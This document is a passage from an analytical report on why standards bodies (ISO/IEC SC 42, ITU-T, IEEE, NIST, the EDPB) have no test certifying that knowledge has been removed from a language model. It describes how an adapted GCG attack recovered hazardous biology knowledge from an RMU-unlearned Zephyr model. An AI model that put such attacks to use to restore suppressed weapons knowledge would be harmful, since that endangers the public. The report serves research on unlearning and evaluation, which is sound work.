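| ISO/IEC TS 25569 | Early working-group draft, June 2026 | January 2028, the last date in the proposal |
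| ISO/IEC 24029, part 3 | Ballot on the proposal agreed, April 2023 | None found |
| ISO/IEC 27555, new edition | Draft, 2026 | None found |
| ITU-T X.scm-llm | Under study since April 2026 | First quarter of 2028 |
| ITU-T X.sg-GenAId | Under study since September 2025 | October 2027 |
| IEEE P3417 | Active project since September 2023 | None found |

### When Europe treats a model as anonymous

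The nearest thing to an official test of what a model contains comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's data protection authorities. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, the board explained when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. This matters because European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information.

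The Board set two conditions. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. An authority judging these likelihoods must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The first condition covers attacks on the weights, so it requires more than a test of non-disclosure.

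To apply the opinion to the Corvane valve, a certifier would first have to replace "personal data" with "the opening pressure", because the opinion concerns information about identifiable people. A certificate for a state secret also has to cover a pressure that the model works out from a purchase order and a catalogue. That case would still have no clear equivalent in the opinion, because the Board asks about people whose data were used in training.

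The certifier would then have to decide which means an attacker is reasonably likely to use. For personal data, this depends under European law on factors such as cost, time and the available technology. Few people would spend $100,000 to recover a stranger's address from a model, but a foreign intelligence service might spend far more to recover a weapon design. Applying the same wording to weapon designs would therefore require a much harder test, which the opinion does not describe.

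The certifier would also need a number for "insignificant", and the Board gives none. It lets national authorities decide case by case and lists evidence they can consider, such as how the developer selected the data and how well the model resisted known attacks. This flexibility suits a regulator, which can investigate, ask for more evidence and change its mind.

### Why the rules for wiping a disk do not transfer

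NIST already has guidance on certifying that information has been removed from storage media. Special Publication 800-88, first published in 2006 and last revised in 2025, describes three levels of sanitisation. Clearing a drive protects against simple recovery methods. Purging it makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and destroying it also makes the drive unusable. The 2014 edition includes a sample certificate for an organisation to fill in afterwards.

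Purging offers the kind of assurance a weapons laboratory would want for a model, but the procedure fails at nearly every step when applied to a fact in the weights.

| Step | Storage drive | One fact in a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the information | Every storage location has an address | Nobody can list all the weights that hold the fact |
| Erase it | Overwrite every location, or destroy the encryption key | Overwriting every weight destroys the model |
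| Check the result | Read locations back and compare them with the expected pattern | Weights without the fact have no expected pattern |
| Sign the certificate | Record the drive, the method and the person who checked it | A fingerprint identifies the file, but nobody knows how reliably the method removes facts |

Destroying the encryption key is the neatest way to erase an encrypted drive, because it makes everything on the drive unreadable at once. A laboratory could do the same to its archive of secret documents, but this would not remove what a model had already learned from them, because documents have to be decrypted before a model is trained on them.

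The guidance for drives also depends on knowledge of how they store data. Some older procedures called for many rounds of overwriting, but according to the 2014 edition, a single pass on a magnetic disk typically prevents recovery even in a laboratory. Engineers could conclude this because they understood how a disk records a bit and what trace an overwritten bit might leave, whereas nobody has a comparable account of how a language model stores a fact.

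SP 800-88 still works for an entire model. A laboratory that erases every copy of a set of weights can certify that it has done so. This would satisfy a regulator that had ordered a company to destroy a model, but it does not help anyone who wants to keep using the model.

### Explanations for the missing test

None of these bodies appears to have published an explanation of why it has not written an absence test. The table separates the obstacles the sources document from the claim that each obstacle is why no test exists.

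| Explanation | The obstacle itself | That it held up a test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows everything a model contains | Documented by SC 42 | Partly documented |
| No agreed definition | Documented | Inferred |
| No method with known error rates | Documented | Inferred |
| Attacks change faster than standards | Documented by dates | Inferred |
| Test material is secret | Documented by NIST | Inferred |
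| Demand is split between privacy and security | Inferred from the projects' scopes | Inferred |
| Committees prefer standards for management processes | Partly documented | Inferred |

The SC 42 proposals come closest to explaining why no standards body has defined a test. They note the limits of unlearning and propose de-identifying the data, so that nothing has to be removed later. The difficulty of knowing what a model contains is most serious for personal data, because a developer who has trained a model on billions of web pages cannot list everyone mentioned in them. It is less serious for a weapons laboratory, which knows its own secrets but may not know all the harmless facts from which a model could infer them.

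Researchers disagree about what unlearning means, and the two NIST descriptions of it also differ. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* argues that removing chosen data points cannot meet all the requests that regulators, businesses and others may make, and that researchers should work on removing knowledge instead. A committee could still write a standard despite this disagreement by defining several claims, as Common Criteria defines several levels of resistance, and requiring each certificate to name one.

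**Error rates.** A committee can settle a definition by voting, but it needs experiments to find out how often a test misses knowledge that is present. This is probably the most important reason that no standards body has defined a test. NIST acknowledges in AI 800-1 that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards against misuse are adequate under real-world conditions. It also warns that a model's performance on one task may not be reliable evidence about another, even when the two look related. Until somebody has measured how often an absence test misses realistic hidden facts, any pass mark a committee set would be a guess.

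Work on 27091 started in 2023 and reached a final draft about three years later, and the timetable for TS 25569 runs for more than three years from the proposal. RMU's reported resistance to the GCG attack lasted about six months, so a standard that named particular attacks would be out of date before publication. A standard could instead set the rules of the test, such as the attackers' access and budget, and let the testers choose the attacks. The slow pace of standards work doesn't explain why nobody has written those rules.

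Secrecy can explain at most part of the lack of a test. NIST notes that information about some risks, such as the development of chemical and biological weapons, may be closely guarded, and that developers may lack access to the experts they need. International committees are poorly suited to handling such material. SC 42 has 75 national bodies and more than 800 experts, according to its business plan, and no government would circulate questions about its nuclear weapons among them. But a standard can specify how to write and protect a set of questions without containing any, and secrecy cannot explain why there is no test for knowledge of a novel or of someone's medical records. A weapons agency could also have a test that it has never disclosed, so a public search cannot establish that none exists.

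Split demand may be one reason no test has been defined. Most of the projects described here protect personal data, while AI 800-1 deals with misuse. Privacy regulators and biosecurity officials need different certificates, so neither group can count on the other's support for the work. This explanation seems plausible, but it is inferred only from what the projects cover. None of the committee papers found describes such a disagreement.

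SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The committee has since published one standard on assessing the impact of AI systems and another for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001. A 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has procedures and follows them, but it does not show what a particular set of weights contains. Management standards suit a committee because they apply to almost any organisation and don't become obsolete when somebody invents an attack. SC 42 does not avoid technical tests altogether, since it is also working on robustness and on the new testing series.

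### The argument that a standard would come too soon

Some of these obstacles are also reasons to wait. A weak standard could do more harm than having none, because people would trust the certificate and drop other protections.

The history of RMU shows how this might happen. In the spring of 2024, a standards body could reasonably have required, on the best published evidence, that an unlearned model score within five percentage points of chance on WMDP biology, keep nearly all its general knowledge and resist GCG. The RMU version of Zephyr that Łucki's team attacked would probably have passed until that September, when the team's adapted version of GCG recovered much of the knowledge. A developer that had relied on the certificate to publish the weights in June could not have recalled them.

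Standards committees can withdraw or revise a document, but usually not within weeks. Meanwhile, buyers and courts may keep treating a certificate as proof that the developer took proper care. In AI 800-1, NIST recommends voluntary practices and warns that following them cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. A certificate of absence would be much harder to qualify in this way, since its purpose is to let someone stop worrying about the knowledge.

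Having no standard also has drawbacks, which depend on what happens to an uncertified model. If the law presumes that weights trained on nuclear secrets are restricted, they stay restricted. The agency can't use the model elsewhere, but the secrets are no less safe, so it can wait for a better test. A company that plans to publish its weights doesn't need a certificate and can cite whichever benchmark score it chooses. In that case, waiting for a better test leaves the public with weaker evidence than an imperfect standard might provide.

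The objection is also stronger against a pass mark than against a common method of testing and reporting. A standard could require developers to disclose the attackers' budget, the reference model and every failed attempt, without declaring any result good enough. Vassilev and colleagues take a similar first step for attacks on AI by offering a shared vocabulary that later standards can build on. Even if a standard required only disclosure, a developer could advertise that it had tested its model "to the standard", and some customers would assume the model had passed.
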